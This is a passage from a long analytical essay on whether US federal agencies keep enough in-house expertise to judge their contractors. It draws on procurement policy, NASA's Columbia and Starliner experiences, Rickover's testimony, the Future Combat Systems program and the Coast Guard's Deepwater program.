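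This duty is the closest that general United States policy comes to requiring a smart buyer. An employee who can formulate alternatives can check a contractor's claims and may also notice an option or a danger that the contractor left out. But the letter does not set a number of such employees or require them to pass an examination, so each agency decides when it has enough.

According to the National Law Review's summary of OFPP's 2010 proposal, agencies would also have to review existing contracts to check whether the work had changed so much that government authority had passed to the contractor. The Bureau of the Budget had described this kind of gradual change in 1962, and a check made only when a contract begins would miss it.

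### Which rules are in force

The FAIR Act remains law, and OMB does not appear to have withdrawn Letter 11-01. In a 2012 correction, OFPP addressed the letter to the heads of executive departments and agencies, so it covers defense as well as civilian agencies.

In 2025 the president ordered the FAR Council (OFPP, the Defense Department, NASA and the General Services Administration) to rewrite the entire acquisition regulation. The council aimed to remove text that was neither required by statute nor "essential to sound procurement". It began by publishing temporary replacements for each part, and virtually all agencies adopted them, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

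The council kept most of the rules on inherently governmental functions in this first stage. Schwabe's *Part 7* (2025), another law firm's line-by-line comparison of the old and temporary texts, shows that the council simplified the wording but kept both lists, the written determination and the emphasis on officials' discretion. The council deleted the subpart on A-76 competitions.

In June 2026 the council proposed a permanent version, which would move these rules from the part on planning purchases to the part on service contracts. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* concluded that the substantive standard would stay the same. According to PolicyRisk's *Revolutionary Overhaul Part Deux Hits Federal Buying* (2026), the proposal would also make the removal of the A-76 rules permanent, on the ground that Congress has blocked new competitions since 2008. That ban protects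 only work that federal employees already do, so an agency can still give a new task to a contractor without holding a competition against its own staff, and its engineers then never get the chance to learn it.

On November 9, 2026, OMB's deputy director for management, Eric Ueland, said the rewrite was "in the middle of being completed", according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026). For now, most agencies use the temporary text of 2025 alongside Letter 11-01.

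The permanent version may be less durable than the old one because it would include a process for letting provisions expire if no statute requires them. Schwabe put the period at four years, while Wiley Rein cited the five years in the president's order. Wiley Rein also explained that provisions would stay in place until the council removed them through a further rulemaking. The definition of an inherently governmental function rests on a statute, but much of the detail in the two lists does not, so a future council might be able to drop that detail.

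### A signature on a reactor requirement

Suppose an agency is buying a small reactor, producing 100 megawatts of heat, for a base on a remote island. If the base loses electric power, the reactor shuts down and its pumps stop, but the fuel keeps giving off heat. The agency hires a contractor to work out what emergency cooling the reactor needs. The contractor compares diesel pumps, batteries and a tank of water that cools the reactor by boiling away. It recommends a 25-tonne tank and drafts the requirement, which an official signs.

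One official might be able to redo the key reasoning. By a standard approximation, the leftover heat averages about 0.6% of full power over the first day, or 0.6 megawatts, which adds up to 52 gigajoules. Boiling away a tonne of water absorbs about 2.26 gigajoules, so the reactor needs about 23 tonnes for one day. Over three days the heat averages about 0.45% of full power, and the same calculation gives 52 tonnes. The official sees that the proposed tank will last little more than a day and asks why the contractor thought this was enough. The contractor had assumed a repair crew would arrive the next morning, but winter storms sometimes cut the island off for three days, so the official sends the requirement back.

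Another official can't do this calculation. He reads the same report, which contains no false statements, confirms that it compares three options and that the contractor's own reviewers have approved it, and signs.

Most of the rules apply to the two officials in the same way. Both approved the document that defines the requirement, as the acquisition regulation demands. The contractor supplied an analysis and a draft, which the regulation generally allows. Its recommendation counts as advice under the FAIR Act. Both officials could have refused to sign, so the contractor had no formal power to commit the government.

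Letter 11-01 gives a critic more grounds for objection. The second official had no alternative in mind and received something very close to a finished product, so a critic could argue that the contractor preempted his decision, and also that his agency lacks the staff to formulate alternatives for a critical function. The official might answer that an engineer down the hall could have done the calculation. Even if he never asked her, having her on staff might satisfy the duty to keep enough staff, because that duty falls on the agency as a whole.

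The agency's paperwork would probably not settle the argument. An official makes the written determination about the tasks in the contract when the agency submits the statement of work, before the contractor has done any analysis. Nobody has to test whether the person who will sign off on that analysis can understand it. An agency that had lost most of its experts might sincerely report that it had enough expertise, because nobody left there would know what questions they were failing to ask.

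A reviewer could learn more by asking each official which assumption would change the recommendation if it were wrong. The first official could name the repair crew's arrival. Naval Reactors includes a similar check in its ordinary reviews.

### What happens in practice

GAO looked into a similar problem at the Department of Homeland Security in 2007. The department had committed $1.2 billion in fiscal 2005 to four types of professional and management support. GAO reviewed 117 statements of work and found that more than half covered services that closely support inherently governmental functions, such as developing policy and planning purchases. It then studied nine cases in detail and found that officials had not assessed the risk that contractors' judgments would sway government decisions.

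Agencies may hire contractors for such work, so these contracts were not necessarily improper. But the officials had neglected the extra care that federal guidance required even before Letter 11-01. The department was also only four years old and under pressure to start programs quickly, so an established agency might have done better.

Congress later required agencies to keep inventories of their service contracts and to review them, partly to find contractors doing work that belonged to officials. An inventory can show how much an agency spends on engineering support and how many contractor employees provide it. The entries for the two officials in the reactor example would be identical, because an inventory can't show whether the official who received an analysis understood it.

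Kettl, the scholar who popularized the idea of the smart buyer, testified to Congress on June 9, 2016. His testimony, *Contracting Fairness* (Kettl, 2016), described how the government's personnel office had relied on a company called U.S. Investigative Services to check the backgrounds of people seeking security clearances. The company's pay depended partly on how many clearances it approved. Some employees falsified records, and the company certified investigations as complete when they were not. The people it investigated included Edward Snowden, who later leaked classified documents, and Aaron Alexis, who killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard.

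Government officials formally decide who gets a clearance, but in these cases they relied on files they could not trust. Greater expertise in reading the files might not have helped much. Someone would have had to repeat a sample of the interviews to check the files.

Kettl also analyzed GAO's list of the federal activities most at risk of fraud, waste and mismanagement, and found that ineffective contract management was a problem in half of the 32 areas. GAO had removed 24 areas from the list over 25 years, and stronger contract management had been essential to half of those removals. This suggests that agencies can improve. But GAO picked these areas because they were in trouble, so the figures can't show how common the problem is elsewhere. They also cover contract management in general, not just who makes technical decisions.

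### Cost, flexibility and scarce skills

Critics argue that the rules ensure an official signs the decision but neglect the judgment behind it. The Bureau of the Budget had much the same worry in 1962. Kettl raised a related concern in 2016, when he told Congress that relying heavily on contractors for long-term missions could erode an agency's capacity to carry them out and make it harder to tell who was responsible for what.

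Defenders of outsourcing often begin by arguing that it saves money. Kettl agreed that the government should buy commercial products when they are cheaper, but he said that nobody had an accepted method for making the comparison. Studies differ in how they count benefits, overheads and a program's lifetime costs. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found that federal employees cost less than contractors in 33 of 35 occupations. A 2012 GAO review of federal pay studies found that their results varied with their methods. Kettl thought that contracting certainly saved money in some cases and might cost more in others. Even a perfect comparison would probably treat each job separately and so leave out the gradual loss of expertise.

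The arguments from flexibility and scarce skills are stronger. Homeland Security officials told GAO that they could not hire people with the right expertise quickly enough through the normal federal process. An agency may need a specialist in earthquake damage for only four months. A federal post for that specialist would be hard to fill, and whoever held it would have little work afterwards. Kettl cited the tax service, which relied on expert contractors to replace outdated information systems while its own senior technology officials managed the contractors closely. The administration behind the current rewrite also puts speed first. OMB (2026) quoted Kevin Rhodes, the head of OFPP, as saying that federal buying should be judged by faster delivery, stronger competition and better value, not by how well people handle paperwork.

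These are good reasons to let contractors do much of the analysis, but weaker reasons for an agency to give up the ability to review it, since review takes far fewer people. Kettl, who wanted the government to expand its partnerships with private suppliers, said it first had to close a serious shortage of skilled acquisition staff. For the island reactor, those staff would have to include at least one engineer who could calculate how long the water would last.

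## NASA and its human spaceflight contractors

Under federal rules, a contractor may inspect a product as long as an official decides whether to accept it. In 1996 NASA gave a contractor much of the work of inspecting the space shuttle and most of the work of preparing it for flight. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. The official investigation describes how NASA, a strong technical agency, lost some of its ability to judge its contractors. But during the flight, NASA's own engineers had worried that Columbia was damaged, and their managers did not act on their concerns, so a shortage of expertise cannot fully explain the accident.

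### From oversight to insight

NASA uses "oversight" to mean that government employees inspect a contractor's work themselves, and "insight" to mean that they review the contractor's own data and performance measures.

Suppose a contractor's technicians tighten 1,000 bolts and get 50 of them wrong. The company's inspector finds 40 of the bad bolts, records them and has them fixed. Under oversight, a NASA inspector also inspects the bolts. If he too catches four faults in five, he finds 8 of the remaining 10, and 2 bad bolts fly. Under insight, a NASA engineer instead reads the records, which show 40 faults and 40 repairs. All 10 remaining bad bolts fly, because nobody recorded them. The real difference would probably be smaller, since a fault that one inspector misses is often hard for anyone to see.

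Reviewing data also has advantages. An engineer with the records of ten flights may notice that most of the faults come from one batch of bolts, which an inspector looking at a single bolt would not see. But the engineer has to know the work well enough to be suspicious when the figures look too good.

### The Space Flight Operations Contract

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the second part of the official accident report, traces the change to the tight budgets of the 1990s. The shuttle program lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. NASA was managing 86 shuttle contracts with 56 firms. Its administrator, Daniel Goldin, wanted NASA engineers to work on the space station and Mars instead of routine launches. In 1995 a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, advised NASA to put shuttle operations under a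 single company. The committee called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" that NASA could manage with considerably less oversight.

José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton that such plans were the biggest threat to crews since the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. At Kennedy, a contractor engineering team and a government one had checked each other's work as they prepared a shuttle for launch. Garcia admitted that this was expensive but thought it was the main reason for the shuttle's success. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had set up after a fatal Apollo fire, called NASA's planned staff cuts a "potential safety concern". In late 1996, however, the panel concluded that streamlining the program had not created unacceptable risks.

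The two main shuttle operations contractors, Lockheed Martin and Rockwell, formed a joint company called United Space Alliance. NASA chose it without a competition and signed the Space Flight Operations Contract on October 1, 1996. The company took over inspecting and modifying the orbiters and joining them to their fuel tanks and boosters. It also trained astronauts and flight controllers, developed flight software, and ran launch and recovery operations. It took over many safety inspections from NASA employees, along with the job of making sure the shuttle's parts worked together. NASA still owned the vehicles, controlled the requirements for major upgrades, managed the overall safety process and decided whether to launch. It would monitor the company's work through audits, surveillance and technical insight.

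The contract also changed United Space Alliance's incentives by letting it keep 35% of any savings, although it had to pass a series of safety "gates" before it could earn a performance fee. NASA therefore had to know whether the company saved money by working better or by leaving something out. Naval Reactors had less reason to worry about this with its laboratories, because their fee did not depend on savings. Supporters of the NASA contract had predicted that it would save $500 million to $1 billion a year by the early 2000s. By one estimate, it saved a total of just over $1 billion in its first six years.

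NASA's own staff and inspections shrank sharply over this period. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave inspection figures for the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the shuttle's engines, boosters and external fuel tank.

| | Early 1990s | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA employees on the shuttle | 3,781 (1993) | 1,718 | −55% |
| Of these, at headquarters | 120 (1993) | 12 | −90% |
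| Contractor employees on the shuttle | 26,310 (1993) | 15,744 | −40% |
| Government inspection points at Marshall | 49,000 (1990) | 13,700 | −72% |
| Contractor inspections at Marshall | 821,000 (1990) | 461,000 | −44% |

The contract cannot explain all of these cuts. NASA had already cut its shuttle staff to 2,596 by 1996, and that reduction made up 57% of the total decline. Marshall's managers successfully resisted handing their contracts to United Space Alliance, so the inspection cuts there were made under the existing contracts, not under the new one.

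What NASA's shuttle employees did and knew probably mattered more than how many there were. In 2002 NASA had one employee on the shuttle for about every nine contractor employees, roughly the ratio between Naval Reactors and its laboratories a year later. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that experienced engineers had changed jobs and that less experienced ones had moved into management positions to monitor the contract. NASA came to depend on contractors for technical support and on United Space Alliance to identify, track and resolve problems. In a hearing transcript published by SpaceRef (2003), a questioner also read from a report according to which NASA's skill base was still eroding as more work moved to the contract.

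NASA had received similar advice before the accident. After several close calls in 1999, a team under Harry McDonald, the director of another NASA center, reported that some important technical areas were "one-deep", meaning they had only one expert. The team wanted NASA to fill the gaps mainly with its own employees. NASA's leaders accepted that the cuts had gone too far and in 2000 announced that the human spaceflight centers would hire several hundred people.

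Kennedy's inspection records show how hard it had become to tell whether the contractor was doing good work. Kennedy had cut government inspection points by more than 80%. From October 2000 to March 2003, its inspectors recorded only 20 rejections in 141,127 inspections, or about one in 7,000. But inspectors told the board that managers discouraged them from rejecting work and wanted them to help the contractor fix it instead, which left no record of the fault. A manager who trusted the rejection rate would have seen no reason to send more inspectors, even though some parts stamped "ground test only" had flown in space.

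Restoring every old inspection would not have been sensible either. The list of required inspections included some unnecessary ones and left out many critical items. For two years, Kennedy staff had asked for one more government check of the main engines before installation, but managers had refused because they lacked the people. The investigators considered these weaknesses serious but unrelated to the loss of Columbia.

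### Why Columbia was lost

About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external tank and struck the left wing. It made a hole in the panels that protected the wing from heat. During the return to Earth, hot air entered through the hole and melted the aluminum structure inside.

The tank, which shed the foam, came under one of the contracts that Marshall had kept, so United Space Alliance did not manage it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found no evidence that moving work to one company had by itself added technical risk, but it found that transferring responsibilities had made a complicated program more complicated and had created barriers to communication.

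Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Two flights before Columbia's last mission, a piece of foam from the same area of the tank hit a booster. At the review before the next launch, officials repeated earlier reasons for thinking foam was not dangerous, and nobody seriously challenged them. The official who led the management team during Columbia's mission later looked up that reasoning and called it "lousy" in an email.

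Managers were also under pressure to stay on schedule. The White House had told NASA to prove it could finish a reduced space station on time and within budget before it could hope for anything larger. NASA planned to launch the last major American piece on February 19, 2004. A problem on one shuttle flight could delay the others, and Columbia was due to visit the station in October 2003. Grounding the fleet to investigate foam would have put the deadline at risk.

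NASA's safety offices were poorly placed to challenge shuttle managers. The shuttle program paid for much of their work, so their budgets depended on the managers they were supposed to check. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, which ran the shuttle program, one division chief represented the program, the center and headquarters at important points in the safety process. When he reviewed whether the shuttle was ready to fly, he was partly judging his own work. Safety staff said little in the meetings about Columbia.

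The Columbia Accident Investigation Board treated the loss of NASA's in-house technical capability as one of these weaknesses. IFPTE, a union representing NASA engineers, put more emphasis on budget cuts and outsourcing, which it said had harmed safety and NASA's ability to pass on core technical knowledge. The union had a direct interest in protecting federal jobs, but it was right that the staff cuts had removed people who used to check the work.

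### How much lost expertise explains

The clearest evidence against lost expertise as the main cause is what NASA's engineers did during the flight. The Debris Assessment Team, co-led by Rodney Rocha of NASA, studied the foam strike and asked for pictures of Columbia in orbit. Program managers refused, so the team had to show that the damage was dangerous without the pictures that could have shown it. Engineers at NASA's Johnson and Langley centers exchanged worried emails, but these never reached the mission managers. Some engineers even worked after hours to simulate a landing with a burst tire.

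These engineers had the middle level of buyer knowledge, enough to find what the case for safety had left out, but they lacked the authority to order the pictures or make the managers listen. The team's briefing took 40 minutes, and the managers reduced it to a three-minute topic at their own meeting. The managers had decided before any analysis that the strike was a maintenance problem.

Expertise mattered more in calculating the damage. The team relied partly on Boeing engineers who used a computer model called Crater to predict how deeply debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The piece that hit Columbia was about 400 times larger than the objects the model had been built for. Boeing had recently moved this work from California to Houston, and few of the experienced engineers had agreed to move. The shuttle program had predicted that the transfer would increase risk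 through 2003. Columbia's flight was the first on which the Houston engineers did the analysis without guidance from California, and nobody at NASA asked the California engineers for help.

A NASA specialist who knew Crater well would probably have objected to using it this way, but understanding the warning did not require much specialist knowledge. A line at the bottom of a slide compared the estimated volume of the foam, 1,920 cubic inches, with the 3 cubic inches in the test data. That is a ratio of 640 to one, which investigators later reduced to about 400. Other lines on the slide suggested that the model exaggerated the damage, which made the warning easier to ignore.

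The 1996 contract is also hard to blame because the Challenger accident, a decade earlier, involved the same problems. Hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the boosters, and the presidential commission found acceptance of a recurring fault, schedule pressure and safety staff who did not speak up. NASA had required its contractor to prove that launching was unsafe, when it should have required proof that launching was safe. Kennedy's practice of having a contractor team and a government team check each other had not prevented that mistake.

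But authority depends partly on expertise. The board noted that safety officials who challenged a program decision usually faced people who had more information and were better able to analyze it. A safety office with its own engineers and test equipment could have fired foam at a wing panel, as the investigators did after the accident, and shown managers the result. So the loss of expertise probably explains much of the safety staff's silence and some of the trust in Crater. It explains much less about the decision to refuse the pictures. Even with pictures, NASA might not have saved the crew, since it had no plan for an orbiter too badly damaged to land.

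### What NASA took from the Navy

The investigators took up NASA's earlier comparison with the Navy's submarine programs because both organizations ran dangerous, complex machines and Naval Reactors had avoided a reactor accident. They also looked at SUBSAFE and at the Aerospace Corporation, which verifies that rockets are ready for Air Force launches. In all three they saw technical staff who controlled the requirements and did not have to give way to managers worried about money or time.

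By contrast, the shuttle program controlled its own schedule, budget and technical requirements, and could waive those requirements itself. It had granted 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the orbiter and kill the crew, and more than 36% of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards and alone could waive them. The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

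This recommendation fits the rest of the submarine program better than it fits Naval Reactors, whose director is also responsible for cost and schedule. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* reports that Admiral Bowman told a House Science Committee hearing in October 2003 that he was both the program's director and its chief safety officer, and that he heard about safety problems as they happened, without layers of management in between. But NASA could not count on having an engineer in charge. Sean O'Keefe, then its administrator, had come from the federal budget office and said that he was not a "rocket scientist". Separating technical authority from the program was a safer choice for an agency whose leaders might not be able to judge a technical dispute.

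Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the Columbia investigation, gave the committee a new reason for the change. NASA had recently argued over whether to send a new crew to the space station, and senior managers had to step in. Gehman did not want safety to depend on such interventions a year or more later, when cost and schedule pressures had returned. Ray Johnson of the Aerospace Corporation added that reviewers had to work closely with the Air Force while remaining separate from the programs they reviewed.

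Sherwood Boehlert, chairman of the House Committee on Science, complained at a September 2003 hearing that NASA was promoting safety changes that did not address the problems investigators had found (hearing record, *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*, 2003). In October he said NASA's first ideas for reorganization fell well short.

NASA eventually adopted a version of technical authority that it spread across its centers. Engineers, safety staff and medical officers can take a disagreement up their own chain of command, outside the program, and finally to the administrator. Before Discovery's launch in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both formally opposed the flight because foam could still break off from part of the tank. O'Connor had resigned as head of the shuttle program ten years earlier over a reorganization. The administrator,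 Michael Griffin, heard their objections and launched anyway, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely, though that does not prove Griffin right. Unlike the managers in 2003, he made the decision openly and knew who disagreed.

New procedures did not immediately change NASA's habits. In comments that SpaceRef published, reviewers of the work to return the shuttle to flight praised the workforce for acting on individual recommendations but thought organizational problems were "still pervasive" in human spaceflight.

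### Commercial crew

NASA gave up more control in its next program for carrying astronauts. It had owned the shuttles and largely paid its contractors' costs. Under the commercial crew program, companies designed and owned their spacecraft and sold NASA flights to the space station at a fixed price. In 2014 NASA awarded Boeing a contract worth up to $4.2 billion for its Starliner capsule and SpaceX one worth up to $2.6 billion for Crew Dragon. NASA set the safety requirements, reviewed test results and had to certify each capsule, but it did not direct the detailed design.

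Dragon first carried astronauts in May 2020 and has taken crews to the station regularly since then, so a capsule can succeed without NASA directing its design. SpaceX had the advantage of having flown cargo to the station for years, so both the company and NASA already had experience with an earlier version of the spacecraft.

On the first uncrewed flight of Boeing's Starliner, in December 2019, a clock error made the spacecraft burn too much fuel, and it never reached the space station. Steve Stich, who managed the program for NASA, said in 2020 that his staff had perhaps spent more time on SpaceX because its methods were new to them, and not enough on Boeing's more traditional approach. NASA had engineers who could examine Boeing's software, but it assigned too few of them to do so. A buyer with limited staff has to guess where contractors are most likely to go wrong, and it can underestimate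 the risk of relying on a familiar company.

In June 2024 Starliner took Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the station on a test flight planned to last about eight days. Five of its thrusters failed during the approach, and helium leaked from the propulsion system. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring the astronauts home safely. NASA's engineers took part in ground tests of a thruster but still could not predict its behavior with enough confidence. NASA sent Starliner back without them that September, and the astronauts returned on a Dragon in March 2025.

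Starliner landed without serious trouble, but one safe landing is weak evidence that the risk was acceptable. NASA's decision was nearly the reverse of the one in 2003. This time it asked for proof that the return was safe, and it refused to bring its astronauts home on Starliner without that proof. Technical knowledge helped NASA do this, as did competition, because with Dragon available it could reject Boeing's advice without stranding the astronauts.

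In February 2026, NASA published the findings of its investigation into the flight of Boeing's capsule with two astronauts aboard. It classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in the tests meant to qualify parts for flight, poor leadership and a breakdown of trust and culture. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, wrote that the agency had let its wish for two companies that could fly astronauts influence engineering decisions. He also said that NASA had not fully understood the extent of Boeing's design compromises and inadequate testing.

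The two companies worked for the same buyer under the same type of contract, so their own abilities must explain much of the difference in their results. Commercial crew therefore weakens the case for a buyer directing its contractor's design. It also strengthens the case for a buyer being able to check that design, because NASA still needed people who could notice a missing thruster test before the launch.

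NASA now has fewer engineers. In 2025 about 3,900 employees accepted offers to leave under the Trump administration's program to shrink the federal workforce. These and normal departures would reduce NASA's civil service from about 18,000 people to about 14,000. Not all of those who left were engineers, but people who leave voluntarily tend to be close to retirement or able to find other work easily, and both groups include many experienced specialists.

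In February 2026 Isaacman ordered NASA to rebuild its core technical skills and convert some contractor positions into government jobs. This could restore expertise faster than hiring graduates, because contractors' engineers may already know the hardware. However, some of NASA's reviewers would then be overseeing the companies that trained them.

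## The Defense Department and the loss of technical staff

NASA had engineers who saw that Columbia might be damaged, but in 1970 Rickover told Congress about a submarine for which the Navy had almost nobody to notice a problem. The NR-1 was a small nuclear-powered research vessel, built to dive deeper than any nuclear submarine before it. Rickover's office controlled its reactor. The Naval Ship Systems Command was responsible for the rest of the design but had not assigned anyone to it full time.

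Rickover told the House Committee on Appropriations that the people who understood submarine design had moved to administrative offices. He wrote what he called "a rather forceful letter", and the command assigned two people. He said the NR-1 would probably not have been in operation by 1970 without his intervention.

The comparison is useful because both parts of the design belonged to the same vessel and navy in the same years, but the customer for one part had its own engineers while the customer for the other had almost none. However, the account comes from Rickover, who ran the better-staffed part, and nobody can check what would have happened if he had stayed out of the other. The NR-1 worked, so it is an example of a gap that Rickover said he had found in time rather than of a failure.

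### Checkers and doers

Rickover blamed such gaps on the offices that the Defense Department kept creating to evaluate other people's work. These offices recruited from the small number of technical people in the services. That left the technical offices with fewer engineers, who spent more of their time answering the evaluators' questions. "So now we have more checkers than we have doers," he said. He claimed his own senior engineers were lucky to spend 5% of their time on technical work.

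The problem had started much earlier. In 1948 the chief of the Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics told Rickover that his bureau had representatives on 203 committees. He sent them so that other people would not make technical decisions in his field without him.

Rickover objected to reviewers who could delay a project but could not have done the work themselves and were not responsible for the result. He can't have objected to all checking, because Naval Reactors also checks other people's work. He mainly criticized the Defense Department's cost analysts, who he said generally lacked technical expertise. Any project with a lifetime cost above $100 million, which included every new submarine design, had to go through years of studies while the cost of propulsion equipment rose by 10% to 15% a year.

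Rickover stood to gain from this argument, since he had spent six years pushing for a faster submarine against Pentagon opposition, and fewer reviewers would have meant fewer people able to block it. Engineers can say how fast a submarine will go, but somebody also has to ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere. His testimony is better evidence of how much engineering time the reviews took than of whether they were worthwhile.

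### GAO's answer to Rickover

GAO examined Rickover's proposals after he retired in January 1982. During the 1970s, the three largest Navy shipbuilders had filed claims for extra payment that reached $2.7 billion, and the Navy eventually settled them for $1.5 billion. Only two private yards could build nuclear ships. They had few commercial customers and the Navy had no other suppliers, so neither side could easily stop dealing with the other. Rickover wanted the Navy to bargain harder and to start building nuclear submarines again in one of its own yards, which would give it another supplier and a way to judge whether private prices were reasonable.

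GAO's *Assessment of Admiral Rickover's Recommendations To Improve Defense Procurement* (1983) agreed with Rickover that the government should be a more demanding customer. GAO wanted officials to give more weight to a contractor's past performance, have the power to reject unrealistically low bids, and set a deadline for claims. It did not accept his conclusion on building submarines in-house, though it called this "a close judgement call". Reopening a Navy yard would cost several hundred million dollars, and GAO wanted better evidence that the country needed one. In the 1950s and 1960s, some Navy yards had cost about 30% more than private ones. Rickover himself had complained in 1970 about high costs at the Navy's Portsmouth yard.

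This disagreement was mainly about who should build submarines, and it did little to weaken his case for engineers who could judge them. GAO listed stronger in-house technical capability as one advantage of reopening a yard, but warned that running the yard could stretch the Navy's already thin technical staff.

GAO also opposed Rickover's proposal to end or sharply cut support for research that companies chose for themselves. The government paid for part of this research through its contracts, and these payments averaged 2% to 3% of the contracts' value. GAO thought the government would miss some of industry's best ideas without it.

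### Contractors take over the whole system

The department then cut the staff who might have made it a more demanding customer. By one of its estimates, its civilian workforce shrank by 38% from 1989 to 2002, with many of the losses in acquisition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition* (2010) cites another department figure, a reduction of more than 50% in the acquisition workforce from 1994 to 2005. The two figures cover different groups and years, so neither confirms the other.

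In the 1990s the department also gave some contractors "total system performance responsibility". The government specified what the finished system had to do, and the contractor decided how to do it and took responsibility for making the parts work together. This required fewer government engineers, but it also meant that the government often did not know why the contractor had made each design choice. The Air Force used the approach for a new set of missile-warning satellites and chose Lockheed Martin to develop them in 1996. The first of these designed to stay high above a fixed point on the equator reached orbit in 2011, about nine years late.

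A lead systems integrator could have an even larger role. It might help write the requirements, choose the suppliers, combine the parts and test the result. According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies turned to integrators largely because they had concluded they lacked the expertise to run such programs themselves. Supporters also argued that private companies knew more about fast-moving commercial technology.

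### Future Combat Systems

In 2003 the Army hired Boeing as the lead systems integrator for Future Combat Systems, with Science Applications International Corporation as Boeing's partner. The program was meant to replace most of the Army's combat equipment with 14 major systems, including crewed and uncrewed vehicles, that would share one information network. It depended on at least 46 critical technologies, most of them immature, and an estimated 63 million lines of code. The Army planned to develop everything in about five and a half years, less time than it usually takes to develop a single weapon.

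The Army had sensible reasons for wanting help, as GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) explains. Its experts on armor, artillery and aviation worked in separate communities and had a poor record of designing equipment that fitted together. The Army had too few people to staff a separate office for each vehicle and too little expertise in software, which controlled an estimated 95% of the system's performance. Contractors traditionally made most of their money in production, and Army leaders hoped that paying a company well for development would lead it to put more effort into that work. The Army kept a veto over the choice of the main subcontractors.

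Boeing and its partner still greatly outnumbered the Army on the joint teams that ran the program. The team developing the network had 28 company representatives for every one from the Army. An Army representative who spent a 40-hour week only following the companies' work would have had less than an hour and a half for each company representative. On the team for crewed ground vehicles, which the Army understood better, the ratio was about 15 to 1. Some of the Army's representatives were themselves contractors.

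Naval Reactors closely reviewed its laboratories' work even though they had far more staff than the office did, so a high ratio does not prove that a buyer is weak. The Army's more serious problem was that it had the fewest people in the areas it knew least about.

Boeing had several roles that made its work hard to judge. It was developing the basic software through which every vehicle would communicate, which GAO compared to a computer's operating system. It also worked with the Army to refine the requirements and jointly led the organization that tested prototypes. Some Army testers worried that they could not be independent enough. If Boeing said that a requirement was impossible to meet, an Army official without software expertise would have struggled to tell whether it was only inconvenient.

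The $17.5 billion contract reimbursed Boeing's costs and allowed a fee of up to 15% for its best efforts, whatever the outcome. The Army would have paid more than 80% of the costs and possibly 80% of the fee by the time of a major design review planned for 2011. Yet GAO had found that most cost growth in weapon programs came after this type of review.

*Defense Acquisitions* (Francis 2005), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, put the planned investment at $108 billion. Two years later GAO reported estimates of at least $163 billion, or about $11 billion for each of the 15 brigades the Army planned to equip. With related programs, the total might have exceeded $200 billion. The department canceled the contract in June 2009 and told the Army to divide the work into separate programs.

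The shortage of staff was only part of the problem, because better engineers could not have helped much if senior officials ignored warnings they already had. The defense secretary's office approved the program in 2003 despite its immature technologies and short schedule. The office's own later cost estimates were significantly higher than the Army's, but it let the Army base its budget requests on the lower ones.

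Requirements also changed. The Army at first wanted ground vehicles that weighed no more than 24 tons, so that a C-130 transport plane could carry them. Vehicles that light could not carry enough armor, so the Army raised the limit to 29 tons and accepted that they would need a larger plane. One reason for the increase was that an advanced armor had proved less effective than expected. The Army was developing that armor itself, so it had been too optimistic even with its own technical staff.

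The department rejected part of GAO's criticism. It said the Army's relationship with Boeing was typical of large weapon programs, while GAO maintained that the program's size and complexity made it unusual.

### Deepwater

The Coast Guard, part of the Department of Homeland Security since 2003, used the same method for Deepwater, a program to replace or upgrade its aging ships and aircraft. Its integrator was a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The best-known failure involved patrol boats that the contractors had lengthened from 110 to 123 feet. The Coast Guard stopped using them in November 2006 because of performance and design problems. Earlier that year it had suspended design work on a new patrol cutter. GAO's *Status of Selected Aspects of the Coast Guard's Deepwater Program* reports that the Coast Guard had committed about $35 million to the integrator's design.

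Other parts of the program went better. GAO's *Coast Guard*, another review of Deepwater, found that 7 of the 10 classes of ships and aircraft were on or ahead of schedule for their first delivery.

As with the loss of Columbia, some of the Coast Guard's trouble with Deepwater came from how it used the engineers it had. Admiral Thad Allen, its commandant, told The Maritime Executive that the service had created a separate structure for Deepwater that "disenfranchised the technical community". The Coast Guard was still dealing with the resulting disagreements among its naval engineers.

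Critics also claimed that the joint venture had certified its own work. A senior Northrop Grumman executive denied this, except for some foreign contracts. In April 2007 the Coast Guard announced that it would take over as integrator and seek competing bids for future ships and aircraft. It set the total cost of the program at $24.2 billion, but GAO's *Case Study 14* found that by May 2011 the cost could reach about $29.3 billion.

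### Limits on integrators and new staff

Congress first addressed conflicts of interest. A 2006 provision of the U.S. Code, *Contracts*, bars an integrator on a major defense system from having a direct financial interest in building any of the parts. An integrator that also sells radars might otherwise write requirements that favor its own radar. One exception lets the integrator build a part that it won in a competition, if the defense secretary certifies that the department prevented a conflict of interest.

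A stricter law followed in 2008. Starting in October 2010, it barred the Defense Department from awarding a new contract for integrator functions on a major system to any company that was not already performing those functions when the law passed. In 2010 Congress passed a similar ban for the Coast Guard, with some exceptions. The defense ban was still in the government's August 2025 edition of the code.

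The department may still hire companies to support its acquisition staff, as long as federal employees decide on the best course of action and the best technical performance. The 2008 law also requires the department to have an acquisition workforce of "the appropriate size and skill level" so that it can do without integrators. Like the federal policy on critical functions, the law lets the department decide how many people that means.

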